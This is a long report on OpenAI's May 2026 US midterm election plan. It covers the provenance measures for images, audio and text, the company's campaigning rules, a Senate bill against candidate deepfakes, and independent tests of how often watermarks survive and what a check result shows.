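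OpenAI published its election plan on 27 May, a month after the Sora app closed. The API stayed open for almost four more months, until 40 days before the US vote. Developers could use it to make clips of up to 20 seconds and extend them to as long as two minutes, whereas NewsGuard's testers had got ten-second clips from the app. New Sora videos could have entered the campaign through the summer and most of September, possibly with no visible mark, but it is unknown how many did.

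Older clips could also resurface at any point in the campaign. If a file still has its Content Credentials, a C2PA reader can examine them without Sora. If a clip has lost its marks, OpenAI's internal search may be the only reliable way to establish where it came from. OpenAI has said that it will permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora, possibly after a last chance to export it, but it did not explain whether it would keep the records its search tools need to recognise old videos.

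### Talks on reviving Sora

OpenAI does not seem to have offered another video generator before December 2026. Field reported that it had dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and was winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney. In November, the product menu on OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* web page listed ChatGPT, Codex and a product called Dots, but no video product.

Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI was discussing the model with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. The startup's founders are Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, former Sora research head Bill Peebles and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the startup would adapt Sora and sell software or services based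 on it, and OpenAI would receive a stake in the company. Neither side had commented publicly.

The negotiators had not settled whether the startup would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. With the weights, the startup could run Sora itself and decide whether to add Content Credentials or a watermark, unless the contract required them.

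## What the May 2026 election plan says about AI-generated media

OpenAI devoted four paragraphs of its 2026 election plan to the provenance of AI-generated media. The rest covered live vote counts from the Associated Press, voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, cybersecurity tools for makers of voting systems, misuse, political ads (which OpenAI would not run), and political bias in ChatGPT's answers.

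In the plan, OpenAI described marking technology it had already announced. Its signed metadata dated from 2024, and it had announced the SynthID watermark and opened a preview of its public checking tool eight days before the plan. OpenAI also offered to work with social media companies and backed two bills in Congress. It could provide the marks and the tool by itself, but social media companies would have to agree to work with it, and Congress would have to pass the bills.

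The plan's provenance measures all applied only to images, but OpenAI described them more broadly, as a way to combat misleading "deepfakes" and to help people check whether "content" they saw had been made or modified with AI. The measures would not have covered a fake like the New Hampshire call, or like the videos of torn ballots that NewsGuard made with Sora, even if someone had made it with an OpenAI product that week. OpenAI promised too much even for images, because the tool looks only for OpenAI's own marks.

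### Coverage on the day of publication

The table shows what OpenAI's products offered on 27 May 2026, as far as the company's own statements settle it.

| Media | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Visible label | Public check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT images | Yes | Yes | Only if the user asked for one | Yes, in preview |
| Codex images | Yes | Yes | Only if the user asked for one | Yes, in preview |
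| API images | Yes, but unknown for two older models | Yes, but unknown for two older models | Only if the user asked for one | Yes, in preview, for marked images |
| Sora video through the API | Unknown | Unknown | None promised | No |
| Generated speech | None announced | Only in Voice Engine, a limited test | Not applicable, but API developers had to tell listeners | No |
| Text | None announced | No | Unknown | No |

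For images, the evidence closest in date to the plan is a help page from 3 June, on which OpenAI wrote that images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API included both marks, without mentioning any exceptions. By November, OpenAI had added an exception for API models that were about to be retired, including the image models gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. If the exception already applied in May, an app built on either model could have given people unmarked images despite OpenAI's statement that API images included both marks.

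Some of ChatGPT's own images may also have lacked Content Credentials. Before the plan came out, Hamza_Javed, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, reported in *C2PA not working on ChatGPT Images* that newly made pictures had none. The reply gave three possible causes: a gradual rollout, a problem with how the user had downloaded the files, or the loss of the metadata along the way. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common the problem was, and OpenAI published no figure for the share of its images that had both marks when they left its systems.

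The visible label was up to the user. By August, OpenAI was advising people who wanted one to request it with a prompt such as "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image", and nothing suggests that images had a label by default in May. Someone who wants to pass off an image as a news photograph will not request a label.

Sora's entries are unknown because OpenAI said generally that all Sora videos had metadata, but its promise in the Sora 2 system card left out the API. In March 2026 OpenAI also wrote that every video had "both visible and invisible provenance signals", but didn't explain what the invisible ones were. Its developer guide to the video API mentions no marks, and the November help page lists sora-2 among the API models that are not covered.

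For speech, OpenAI relied on developers to disclose AI use. Its developer guide, *Text to speech*, required them to tell end users clearly that the voice was AI-generated. This works inside an app, where the developer controls what the user sees and hears, but does little once a user records the voice and sends it to someone else, who hears it without the notice. OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio in July and began marking some text in October.

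### Rules on deception and campaigning

A mark records which tool made a picture but can't record what the user meant to do with it. OpenAI's usage rules cover that. The plan lists three prohibited uses: election interference, "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting) and deception about the origin of AI-generated content.

A user who posts a generated picture of a polling-station queue as a news photograph breaks the rule on origin, even if both marks are intact. A caption calling it an AI illustration avoids this, but the post could still break the rule on demobilization if the caption also tells people to stay at home.

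The plan is worded more specifically than the policy behind it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and the use of a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", but they have no separate line about the origin of AI media. An October 2025 version applied when the plan came out in May. These rules were probably much the same then, because OpenAI's summary of later changes lists none to them.

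OpenAI's rules are less clear about removing a mark. The usage policies forbid "circumventing our safeguards", which might cover it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, explicitly ban the intentional removal of indicators of AI origin, but only for customers of Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Applying such a ban to every image would be awkward, since anyone who takes a screenshot removes the metadata, usually without knowing it was there.

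OpenAI also prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It did not specify in the May plan which media this included, but added "including images and video" in its October update. Under *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an undated OpenAI help page, the ban covers written, audio and visual material, applies to every user, not just official campaigns, and includes implied advocacy. Prohibited examples include robocalls, fake endorsements, "deceptive synthetic media" and messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out.

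Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to write internal memos, analyse polling, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". A volunteer who makes one honest poster for a candidate is probably within the rule, but one who has ChatGPT adapt it for 50 groups of voters is not. That would hold even if every poster were truthful and had a visible AI label, because the rule is meant to limit mass persuasion rather than deception.

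OpenAI wrote that it monitors for violations, with privacy safeguards and "clear review processes", and restricts or terminates violators' access. Users can appeal a penalty. Its investigators also look for patterns of misuse, including covert influence operations, and the company has regularly published reports on such misuse since February 2024.

OpenAI also said that its detection and enforcement had improved since 2024, but gave no figures. During the 2024 campaign, researchers at the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to make personalised ads relevant to the US election in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy at the time explicitly banned campaign material aimed at specific demographics. The experiment was small and did not test OpenAI's 2026 systems, but it shows why a published rule is poor evidence that a tool will refuse. Even good enforcement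 may come too late, since closing an account does not remove a picture that the user has already posted elsewhere.

### The offer to social media companies

OpenAI acknowledged in the plan that most people see AI-generated media on social networks and messaging apps. It said it was "happy to partner" with social media companies that wanted to use provenance marks as "a relevant signal" when deciding which civic content to recommend. It did not name any companies, set a date or say what a platform should do when it finds a mark.

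A parody and a fabricated photograph of ballot stuffing would have the same marks, so a network would need some other way to tell them apart. If it showed all marked election images to fewer people, anyone who wanted a large audience would have a reason to strip the marks, and honest users who left them in place would lose reach. OpenAI's wording avoids the worst of this, because a "signal" can be one consideration among many. For instance, a network might send a marked image to a human reviewer only after it had begun to spread quickly as news.

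In May, networks also lacked a practical way to run OpenAI's checks on large numbers of images. They could already read Content Credentials with their own software, but OpenAI's public tool was a web page for uploading images, which is no use to a company that receives millions of them a day. OpenAI did not announce automated access to its checks until 31 July.

In March, two months before OpenAI's plan, Senator Mark Warner wrote to social media companies, AI developers and makers of media software, urging them to act faster against deepfakes ahead of the midterms. He said voluntary promises were no longer enough and asked for visible safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. OpenAI's plan was voluntary, and a person looking at a picture could not see either of its marks.

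### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

OpenAI wrote that it was "excited to support" two U.S. Senate bills that would advance transparency. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 2346) would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213) would restrict what people may distribute. Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 31 March 2025 with Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet.

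The bill would make it illegal to knowingly distribute "materially deceptive" AI-generated images, audio or video of a candidate for federal office in order to influence an election or raise money. The media must appear authentic, and it must either give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression of someone's appearance, speech or conduct than the unaltered original would, or make them believe that a person said or did something they did not. Axios (2025) described the bill as a ban on such material in political ads, and OpenAI had described it in similar terms in 2024. The text seems to go further, because it applies to any "person, political committee, or other entity" and so could reach an ordinary user who posts a fake of a candidate to sway voters.

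There are three exceptions:

- Broadcasters and streaming services may show the material in genuine news coverage if they clearly tell the audience that its authenticity is in question.
- Newspapers, magazines and online publications that regularly carry news may publish it if they clearly state that it does not accurately represent the candidate.
- Satire and parody are exempt, with no disclosure required.

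A candidate shown in a deepfake could ask a court to stop its distribution and could sue the distributor for damages. The candidate would have to prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require. If the bill had been law in January 2024, President Biden could probably have sued over the New Hampshire calls.

The bill, which OpenAI presented as a transparency measure, would not require anyone to mark AI-generated media. In a lawsuit, though, a trusted OpenAI signature or a SynthID watermark would help a candidate prove that a picture came from an AI tool, which is part of the definition. A prominent visible label, unlike an invisible watermark, might help the defendant, because a reasonable person who reads "made with AI" may not be deceived.

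The bill would also exclude much election deception. Posting a fake image or video of a queue outside a polling station would normally be legal because it shows no candidate, and so would posting a fake notice with the wrong voting date. The *FAIR Elections Act 119th Summary*, from Senator Merkley's office, describes a separate bill that would address such notices. It would ban knowingly distributing false AI-generated content about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote, in order to keep people from voting. OpenAI's plan does not mention that bill.

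The main objection to S. 1213 concerns free speech, which senators had already argued about over an earlier version, S. 2770. The Senate Rules Committee approved that version on 15 May 2024 (Akin, *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee*, 2024), one day after OpenAI endorsed it. On 31 July, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected that the bill was "overly broad", would catch ads made with common image and video editing programs, and would "inevitably chill" protected speech because its terms were vague (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2024).

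Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill narrowly so it would survive a constitutional challenge. She had already pointed to the exceptions for satire and news. She also argued that Hawley, a conservative, would not have backed a radical bill.

Fischer overstates the problem with editing programs, at least under the 2025 text, which allows AI in an ad unless the result materially deceives people. Her worry about vagueness is harder to dismiss, and Hawley's support does not answer it. It is unclear, for example, whether a campaign that uses AI to make an opponent look tired and ill has given voters a "fundamentally different" impression of that person's appearance. The bill also does not define satire, so a comedian might need a lawyer to find out whether a sketch qualified. The high standard of proof and a provision that lets the court award legal fees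 to the winner both reduce that risk.

S. 2770 never became law. Its successor went to the Rules Committee on the day Klobuchar introduced it. In June 2026, LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), still listed no amendments or later action. The bill does not appear to have become law by December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

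### Changes since the 2024 plan

OpenAI still supported the ban on candidate deepfakes, one of the few things that had not changed. Its technical measures had improved, with a second mark that could survive a screenshot and a check that anyone could use.

The May 2026 plan has no equivalent of OpenAI's 2024 promise that its image generator would decline requests for pictures of candidates. That doesn't settle what ChatGPT would draw, but the plan put more weight on identifying misleading pictures after someone had made them. In October, OpenAI began answering some election requests with cartoon-like images, which added a measure that applies when an image is created.

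OpenAI's reason for limiting campaign use had also changed. In 2024 it said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and would keep campaigning applications off its platform until it knew more. On the newer help page, OpenAI says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Research could in principle establish how persuasive the tools are, but it is hard to say what would count as having adapted.

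The plan seems to have drawn little public comment from election specialists. *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a report in Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants, mostly summarised it. The report treated the plan as an acknowledgment that AI could influence elections, and described the two image marks as part of an effort to "crack down on deepfakes". That description is generous, since neither mark stops anyone from making or posting a fake. The report also cites a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, in which 62 percent of voters said "false or misleading content" was their biggest worry about AI in politics.

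## The invisible watermark and public checking tool of May 2026

Until spring 2026, a screenshot of an OpenAI image carried no mark. OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for DALL·E 3 images but had not released one by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the watermark that Google DeepMind developed for Google's AI images. Google had by then added it to more than ten billion images and video frames. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adopting Google's watermark. It also announced a public page where anyone could check an image for OpenAI's marks.

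### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. The other, the decoder, scores how strongly a picture seems to contain the resulting pattern, without needing the original picture or the prompt. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any image generator, including another company's.

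Google DeepMind trained an encoder, f, to turn a picture x into a marked copy, f(x), and a decoder to detect the mark. During training, a program alters the marked copy in some ordinary way, such as cropping or compressing it, and the decoder must still recognise the mark. The decoder must also reject altered pictures that never had a mark. Training reduces the average error on both tasks while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, where d measures how different the original and the marked copy look to a person and ε is a small limit on that difference.

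Raising the limit would allow a stronger pattern that survives more damage to the image, but people might start to notice it. Hiding a longer message also makes the task harder. SynthID-O, the version Google offers partners, hides 136 bits (yes-or-no values) in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Such a message can show which company a mark belongs to, and OpenAI's checking tool probably uses this to distinguish its own images from Google's.

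Someone has to set a threshold to turn the decoder's score into a yes or no. Gowal and colleagues describe a way to do this with a reference set of unmarked pictures. Suppose the set contains 9,999 pictures, and four of them score at least as high as the picture being checked. The method adds one to both numbers, which gives 5 in 10,000, or 0.05 percent. If the false-alarm limit is 0.1 percent, the picture counts as marked. If 40 reference pictures had scored that high, the result would be 0.41 percent, and the picture would not count as marked. A stricter limit means fewer false alarms but more missed detections. The false-alarm rate stays within the limit only if the reference pictures resemble the ones that people check.

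Logos, sparse drawings and some black-and-white images are hard to mark invisibly because small changes stand out in them. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company may choose not to mark nearly uniform pictures. This could matter for a fake election notice with only a few black words on a white background.

### Google's test results

To test whether people could see the watermark, Gowal and colleagues made 1,000 pictures with Imagen, Google's image generator. They showed raters either the marked or the unmarked version and asked them to look for visual flaws. Each of the eight watermarking systems tested got 10,000 ratings, half of them for marked pictures. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. In a stricter test during development, team members looked at both versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The goal was a success rate within 10 points of 50 percent, the rate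 expected from guessing.

For the survival test, the researchers used 10,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, because they considered photorealistic pictures the most likely source of misinformation. They marked the photographs and altered them in 30 ways, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting. They set the detection threshold so that an average of 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures would be wrongly flagged across the harshest changes. SynthID-O recognised every unaltered marked picture. The table gives its results for the altered pictures.

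| Type of change | Marks found at random strengths | Marks found at the harshest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as cropping | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| All 30 changes | 99.98% | 99.72% |

The next best system, WAM, found 90.6 percent of marks at random strengths and 83.4 percent at the harshest setting. Gowal and colleagues reported averages for groups of changes, not separate figures for cropping, compression or resizing. They also repeated the test with the photographs at their original sizes, which generally meant shrinking the marked copies, and SynthID-O still found more than 97 percent of the marks at the harshest setting.

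These are excellent results, but Google tested its own product and chose which changes to apply. Even in the harshest setting, the team used only changes that left a picture in reasonable condition with its meaning intact. OpenAI is more cautious on its November 2026 help page, where it warns that heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable.

Google's quality results are for Imagen pictures and its survival results are for photographs, so none of its figures come from OpenAI's images. OpenAI may use a different version of SynthID or a different threshold, and it has published no comparable figures. In its May announcement, OpenAI wrote that the checking tool lets people "reliably detect" its watermark, but it gave no error rate.

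Invisible watermarks survive ordinary changes more easily than deliberate attacks. Researchers have removed them from some images and forged them on others, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that even newer designs still need testing against such attacks. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, so they try to make attacks too slow and expensive to carry out in bulk, partly by keeping the software private and limiting how many checks a person can run. They can also improve the decoder at any time, but they cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation.

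OpenAI similarly limits the number of checks and tells developers not to use repeated queries to work out how to evade the watermark. These precautions should work better against people making many fakes than against someone who needs only one convincing picture for the last weekend of a campaign.

### What the checking tool reports

A user uploads one file to the checking tool, which looks for Content Credentials issued by OpenAI and for OpenAI's SynthID watermark. It reports the two results separately. OpenAI says it does not use the file for training or store it unless the law requires it to, which matters to a journalist checking an unpublished picture.

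At first the tool accepted only images. According to OpenAI's page for the tool, it now also checks audio files and PDFs. It does not check video, a gap the European Broadcasting Union points out in a guide for journalists.

An image can produce four combinations of results:

| Content Credentials | SynthID watermark | What this probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | An OpenAI tool produced this file, and nobody has altered it since |
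| Found | Not found | An OpenAI tool signed this file but added no watermark, or the check missed the watermark |
| Not found | Found | An OpenAI tool processed the picture, and the file later lost its metadata |
| Not found | Not found | The origin is unknown |

OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, gives an example result in which a picture has credentials but no watermark. The picture may be older than the watermark or come from a model that doesn't add one. Either is likelier than the watermark being lost as people shared the picture, because any change to the pixels would also have invalidated the credentials' signature.

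Screenshots and uploads to social networks tend to remove the credentials but leave the watermark. A check that finds only the watermark may not give the model or the time of creation, which the credentials can include.

In the developer version of the check, OpenAI counts credentials as found if the manifest names OpenAI as its issuer and is graded either "trusted" or "valid". A forger can also get a "valid" grade, so the grade matters to anyone who relies on the credentials. On its help pages, OpenAI mentions only trusted manifests, so the public tool may be stricter.

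When the tool finds neither mark, OpenAI refuses to draw a conclusion. Soon after the launch, OpenAI listed four reasons why one of its own images might show nothing:

- Someone or something had stripped the metadata.
- The watermark had degraded.
- The image came from an unsupported source.
- The image was older than the marks.

By November OpenAI had made the list more specific. It said an unsupported source could be a product, a model, a file type or a way of exporting the file, and that compression, cropping, noise and format conversion could degrade the watermark. OpenAI also acknowledged that coverage varied for customers who used its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and told them to ask Microsoft. Someone who sees a picture on social media cannot tell whether any of these exceptions applies.

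OpenAI's refusal is the right policy, though a hurried user could easily read "no OpenAI marks" as "not AI".

### Outside tests of the tool

In *I tested OpenAI’s image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, a writer for the technology site iGeeksBlog tried the tool on three images. It recognised both images from ChatGPT, but in one it found the watermark and no Content Credentials, even though the writer had made that image for the test. As expected, it could not verify the image from Google's Gemini.

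Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested 400 pictures at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Half were AI images posted on X between 21 and 28 April 2026, the first week of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model. The other half were photographs uploaded to Flickr in 2014 or earlier. OpenAI's tool found a watermark in 36 of the 200 AI images and in none of the photographs. It found no Content Credentials, because X removes them from uploads.

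Most of these images seem to be older than the watermark, which may explain the low detection rate of 18 percent. The tool found no watermark in any image posted before 25 April, but it found one in 36 of the 55 images (65 percent) posted from that day on. OpenAI had apparently started marking images more than three weeks before it announced the change.

The other 19 images may have lost their watermarks, or people may have made them before 25 April and posted them later. Some may not have come from GPT-Image-2, since Ali had no metadata to confirm their origin. So 65 percent is only a rough guide to how often the watermark survives on X, but unlike Google's 99.98 percent, it comes from images that people actually shared.

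The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 200 photographs are too few to show that the rate is very low. Ali calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 1.83 percent, about 18 times the rate Google set in its tests.

Ali also ran the 400 pictures through four classifiers. The best, a commercial one from Hive, caught 168 of the 200 AI images and flagged none of the photographs. Together, the four classifiers caught every image in which OpenAI's tool found a watermark, so the watermark exposed no additional fakes in this sample, but it did point to OpenAI as the source. Hive's classifier picked GPT-Image-2 as the most likely generator for only 117 of the images it caught.

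Fact-checkers were using the tool on political images by July. On 7 July an X user posted a picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell, who had rarely appeared in public since going to hospital in June, on life support. Payne (2026), writing for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture. Payne also noticed visual inconsistencies typical of AI images. The watermark survived even though people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

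The McConnell picture is good evidence that the watermark can survive ordinary sharing. We can't tell from this one case how often it does, because a fake that had lost its watermark would not have led to a headline about SynthID.

For a long time, most of Google's users could check for the SynthID watermark only by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored photo that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI in the photo, but in a third test it answered that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, reported that Lead Stories later got contradictory answers about a video and that Gemini seemed to confuse results within a single chat.

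The watermark may have worked in these cases, and the chatbot may have misreported the result. OpenAI's checking tool should avoid that error because it is a separate page that handles one file at a time. It is also better than asking ChatGPT, which had failed to recognise nearly all of NewsGuard's Sora videos.

### How much a result tells the user

An example with invented figures shows how much someone can learn from a positive or negative result. Suppose 1,000 images go viral before an election. Of these, 100 were made with OpenAI's tools, 60 were made with other AI tools, and 840 are real photographs. OpenAI's mark survives in 80 percent of the images made with its tools, and the checking tool wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 900 images made without them.

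The tool correctly flags 80 of OpenAI's images and wrongly flags about one of the other 900. About 80 of the 81 flagged images therefore came from OpenAI, so a positive result is very reliable.

The tool finds nothing in the remaining 919 images. These include 20 OpenAI images that lost their marks and about 60 images from other AI tools, so about 80 are AI-made. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 16 percent to about 9 percent. It is more useful for judging whether the picture came from OpenAI, since that chance falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

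Both results depend on the assumptions. If the mark survived in only 65 percent of OpenAI's images, as in the later part of Ali's sample, about 10 percent of the pictures that tested negative would be AI-made. If the false-alarm rate were 1.83 percent, about 16 of 96 flags would be wrong.

Making the watermark more durable would help little. Even if it survived in every OpenAI image, the 60 images from other tools would still make up almost 7 percent of the images that test negative. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* raised this objection when OpenAI announced the watermark.

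Checking for several companies' marks at once helps more. On 7 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms, Google opened its SynthID Detector portal to everyone. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the portal could detect marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and that support for Apple was planned. If half of the 60 other AI images in the example came from those companies and their marks also survived 80 percent of the time, the portal would detect 24 more of them. The chance that an image with a negative result was AI-made would then fall to about 6 percent.

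### Real photographs edited in ChatGPT

Soon after the launch, OpenAI told users that if the tool found either mark, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools". That claim was too strong, because people also use ChatGPT to edit their own photos, and the edited copy can carry the same marks. By August OpenAI had changed the wording to "generated by, or exported from". By November a positive result meant only that an OpenAI tool had "likely processed" the file. OpenAI added that a mark alone does not show whether its tools generated or edited the content, or how much they changed.

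Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a long queue outside a polling station and asks ChatGPT to brighten the sky. Content Credentials could in principle record the edit and list the original photograph as an ingredient, so a viewer might be able to see that the queue was in the picture before ChatGPT edited it.

It is less clear what OpenAI's own manifest would record. OpenAI says in its developer guide that credentials count as found only if they include an "AI-generation action", but it doesn't explain whether brightening someone's photograph qualifies. If it does, the result could make a real photograph look generated. If it doesn't, the check could report no OpenAI credentials in a file that OpenAI had signed. Either way, the result has fields for the issuer, the model and the time, but none for what changed, so the user would need a separate C2PA reader to see the picture's history.

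The watermark can't provide that history. It shows only that a picture passed through an OpenAI tool, so a brightened photograph gives the same result as an invented scene. Gowal and colleagues list watermarking only part of a file as a problem for future work.

Once the photographer posts the picture on a network that strips metadata, the watermark may be the only mark left. An official who finds the queue embarrassing can then run the picture through the checking tool, get an accurate report that an OpenAI tool processed it, and dismiss it as an AI fake. Microsoft's researchers had warned that an attacker might make a trivial AI edit to discredit a real news photograph, but in this case the photographer made the edit, with no intent to discredit the picture.

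Edits like this could make the figures in the invented example less reassuring. Suppose people had edited 40 of the 840 real photographs in ChatGPT and the watermark survived in 32. The tool would then flag about 113 images, more than a quarter of them photographs of real events. Those 32 flags would not be technical errors, because an OpenAI tool did process the photographs.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the check in Gemini, covers files that its AI "generated or edited". Simons therefore goes too far in writing that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. Even the broader wording can cause disputes. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were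 not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Some of the posters may have used an AI editing feature without realising it, but a voter who saw only the label could easily have concluded that the politicians were sharing fakes.

The opposite mistake can make a fake look partly real. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used Google's AI to create a picture of President Trump on a golf course with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini wrongly told Novak that Grimace had been added to a real photo of the two men. Gemini could not have determined from the watermark which parts were real, so it probably relied on what seemed plausible.

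People also used an AI-altered copy to discredit a real photograph of McConnell. On 12 July, five days after the life-support fake appeared, his office released a photo that included a newspaper. Someone then shared an apparent close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled text, as proof that AI had made the whole picture. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that the close-up was the fake. AI had invented sharp but meaningless letters, whereas enlarging the real photo only made the text blurrier. If the close-up had come from ChatGPT, OpenAI's tool could have found a watermark in it, and whoever shared it could have cited that result as further evidence against the original.

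Thompson settled the question by comparing the newspaper's layout with that day's sports section in The Washington Post. Critics had also pointed to differences between versions of the photo, but PolitiFact reported that the one on McConnell's website appeared to be a simple crop. Neither finding depended on a watermark, and OpenAI similarly advises people to check the original file when they can and have a person review important decisions. The photographer at the polling station could answer the official most convincingly by publishing the unedited file from the camera.

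## Audio marks, text marks and marking laws, July to October 2026

When OpenAI published its election plan in May 2026, its checking tool accepted only images. On 31 July, OpenAI announced that "supported" audio from its tools, including ChatGPT and the API, now carried a SynthID watermark. The checking tool began accepting audio files the same day. OpenAI also opened an automated version of the check that newsrooms, social networks and other organisations could build into their own software.

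It is not entirely clear what "supported" covers. OpenAI's August help page did not list the speech products that added the watermark or mention live voice conversations. Live conversations matter because anyone can record one and share a few seconds of it.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, the automated check accepts MP3, Opus, AAC, FLAC, WAV and PCM files of up to 60 seconds and 50 MiB. Someone with a recording of a long speech has to cut it into pieces, but a piece that is too short may not hold enough of the watermark to detect. The check doesn't accept video, so if a fake speech spreads as a video clip, a fact-checker first has to extract the soundtrack.

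Audio has no signed metadata, so the check looks only for the watermark. The automated version handles one file per request and returns the result immediately. OpenAI strictly limits the number of requests and considers applications for higher limits case by case. A newsroom could probably check a few dozen suspicious clips within the standard limit, but a social network would need OpenAI to approve a much higher one.

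### What a phone call does to an audio watermark

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the sound wave, 44,100 of them per second at CD quality. An audio watermark changes those numbers slightly. In the version of SynthID that Google described for its music generator Lyria in 2023, software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. It adds a faint pattern to the chart and converts the chart back into sound. Google designed the pattern to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. OpenAI may use a different version.

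Compression can damage an inaudible watermark because formats such as MP3 save space by discarding details that people can't hear, and the watermark is hidden among those details. A traditional phone line removes much more, since it carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, and any part of the watermark above that range is lost. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it with another device adds echo and background noise. If the two devices run at slightly different speeds, the watermark's pattern can also fall out of step with the detector.

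A watermark can survive all this if its designers spread it across the frequencies that phones carry and train the detector on damaged recordings. OpenAI announced no detection rates for audio, either for clean files or for phone calls, so it is unknown whether its watermark survives.

Suppose in October 2026 someone uses an OpenAI voice that sounds like a Senate candidate to record a 30-second message saying a polling station has moved. Automated calls play it to thousands of voters, most of whom hang up and have no file to check. A few get it as a voicemail, and one forwards it to a reporter. By then the phone network and voicemail system have probably both compressed the sound, and the voter may have recorded it from a loudspeaker.

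The reporter has an advantage over someone checking a picture on social media because every call played the same recording. One copy with a detectable watermark is enough, and the reporter can ask for more voicemails if the first one shows nothing. If each copy had an independent 30 percent chance of keeping a detectable watermark, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one of five copies kept it. The real figure would be lower, since the same phone systems would have damaged all five copies in similar ways.

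From a positive result, the reporter would learn that the voice came from an OpenAI tool, but not who the caller was or where the polling station was. The local election office could quickly confirm the polling station's location. The caller could also avoid the watermark by using another company's software, as the maker of the fake Biden recording in New Hampshire did.

### Text watermarks in the European Union

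OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October, four weeks before the midterms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents text watermarking as a response to the EU's AI Act and describes it as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, over the following weeks, OpenAI would add an invisible watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex for EU users on free and paid plans. API customers anywhere in the world could switch it on for some models, but it was off by default.

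Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector. OpenAI kept it off the public web because of the risk of missed detections and false alarms. Its experience with the 2023 classifier for AI-written text may have influenced that decision.

OpenAI had been reluctant to mark text for years. In August 2024 it confirmed that it had a working text watermark, The Decoder (2024) reported. OpenAI was holding it back because it was "trivial" to bypass, for example by having another AI model rewrite the text, and because it could harm people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Both problems remained in 2026, but EU law now required text to carry a mark, and OpenAI chose to add one by default only where that law applied.

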